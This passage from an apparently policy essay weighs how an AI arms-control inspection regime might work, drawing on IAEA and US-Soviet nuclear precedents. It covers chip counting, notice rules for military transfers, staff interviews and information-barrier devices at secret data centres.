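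### The case for starting with companies

Companies train the leading AI models, and the Pentagon's use of Claude suggests that it had nothing better of its own for the task. Inspectors at a handful of companies could therefore see much of the most advanced work, including models that governments later adopt, even if state AI stayed closed. They would see less of it once a national project had started, which is a reason to begin soon.

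Baker argues for building a limited inspection system first, with legal powers that let governments close its gaps quickly when they have the political will. All the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA's work expanded from research reactors to every nuclear facility in a state. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before accepting them for long-range missiles, where more was at stake.

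Inspecting companies would let officials test their methods where a mistake would not reveal a military secret. Inspectors could learn to check a working site without exposing trade secrets, as the IAEA did at Capenhurst. For AI, this could include reading chip records and interviewing staff. Amodei says the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. After an incident, inspectors at the companies could help establish what had happened, so neither government would have to rely on the other's account.

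But limited inspection does not always expand. The IAEA covered about as many facilities in the nuclear-weapon states in 2024 as in 1986. Safeguards became much stronger over that period only in countries without nuclear weapons, a change Baker attributes to the shock of the Iraqi case. The voluntary offers had no timetable for wider inspection, and the states that made them had little reason to want one. An AI agreement would be more likely to expand if it set a date for extending inspection to state AI, or a condition that triggered the extension, such as a government starting its own large training run.

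A national project could also make a wider agreement easier. If a government moved all its most advanced training into one organisation, foreign negotiators could deal with a single counterpart with authority over all of it, rather than several competing companies, any of which might race ahead of the others. A few very large sites would also be easier to find and monitor than many small ones. The last step in Belfield's plan for the joint project is to reach agreements with adversaries.

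For this to work, the agreement would have to cover the government project. The United States and the Soviet Union could limit their missiles because each accepted some checks on its own forces. Baker points out that they told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Two rival government projects could lead to a similar agreement, or to two secret programmes, with each government using the other's to justify its own.

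### Counting chips, giving notice and measuring secret sites

Governments could keep inspectors out of state AI and still make the split less hollow by counting all the chips in the country, including the military's. Inspectors would record how many chips factories made and how many crossed the border, then count those at commercial sites. The rest must be somewhere else:

chips at closed sites = made + imported − exported − scrapped − counted at commercial sites

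Suppose the country again has 5 million chips. Inspectors count 4.4 million at commercial sites and the government declares 575,000 at closed ones, leaving 25,000 unexplained. Other countries would know roughly how much computing power the military had, but not how it was being used. The 575,000 declared chips could finish a 10^26 run in about five days, so the count would limit a country's capability only if the agreement also capped the number at closed sites.

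The count would be weakest at the start, because a government could hide chips it had bought before the register opened. Wasil and colleagues mention that a country could also use older chips or make its own. Cost is less of an obstacle. Baker's rough estimates put the direct cost of inspecting chips in data centres at or below what states already accept for nuclear safeguards, provided that ordinary consumer chips cannot be used to get around the rules.

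Governments could also agree to give notice when chips leave the commercial side. The rule should cover each chip until it reaches its final site, to avoid the gap in the American safeguards agreement. It should also require notice when a chip stays where it is but is switched to military work. The notices would be more useful to outsiders if governments published the quantities, as Britain does for nuclear material.

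A stricter rule would resemble India's agreement, under which a facility cannot leave safeguards without the IAEA's consent. Chips that entered the commercial side would have to stay there until they were obsolete. A government might accept this for chips it had imported on that condition, as India did for foreign uranium. But the military could still buy new chips, so the rule would work only alongside a full count of chips.

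Notices for models would be much harder to enforce. A company could report each model it supplied to the armed forces, but if it didn't, inspectors would find nothing missing. They would have to rely on contracts, payments and people. Wasil and colleagues suggest interviewing employees regularly, because a determined government might stop employees from contacting inspectors on their own. An employee who knew of a secret copy could then mention it in a routine interview.

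The most ambitious fix would be to take yes/no measurements at the secret sites themselves, with devices like the information barriers that American and Russian scientists built for warheads. A device might show a green light if a data centre had fewer than an agreed number of chips. It might also test how the chips were connected, and Wasil and colleagues include limits on networking among the rules a treaty could set. Training a large model normally requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, while each copy of a finished model can run on a small group of chips. An army could therefore keep using AI under a networking limit but would have trouble training a very large model at that site.

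Engineers would still have to develop these methods, and Baker lists secure, private checks on hardware as one of the main preparations for any AI treaty. Both the army and the inspectors would also have to trust the device. American and Russian experts spent years on that problem with plutonium, which gives off radiation that nobody can switch off. A data centre's operators, by contrast, can stop a training run before the inspectors arrive and restart it after they leave, so the device would have to stay in place and keep measuring between visits.
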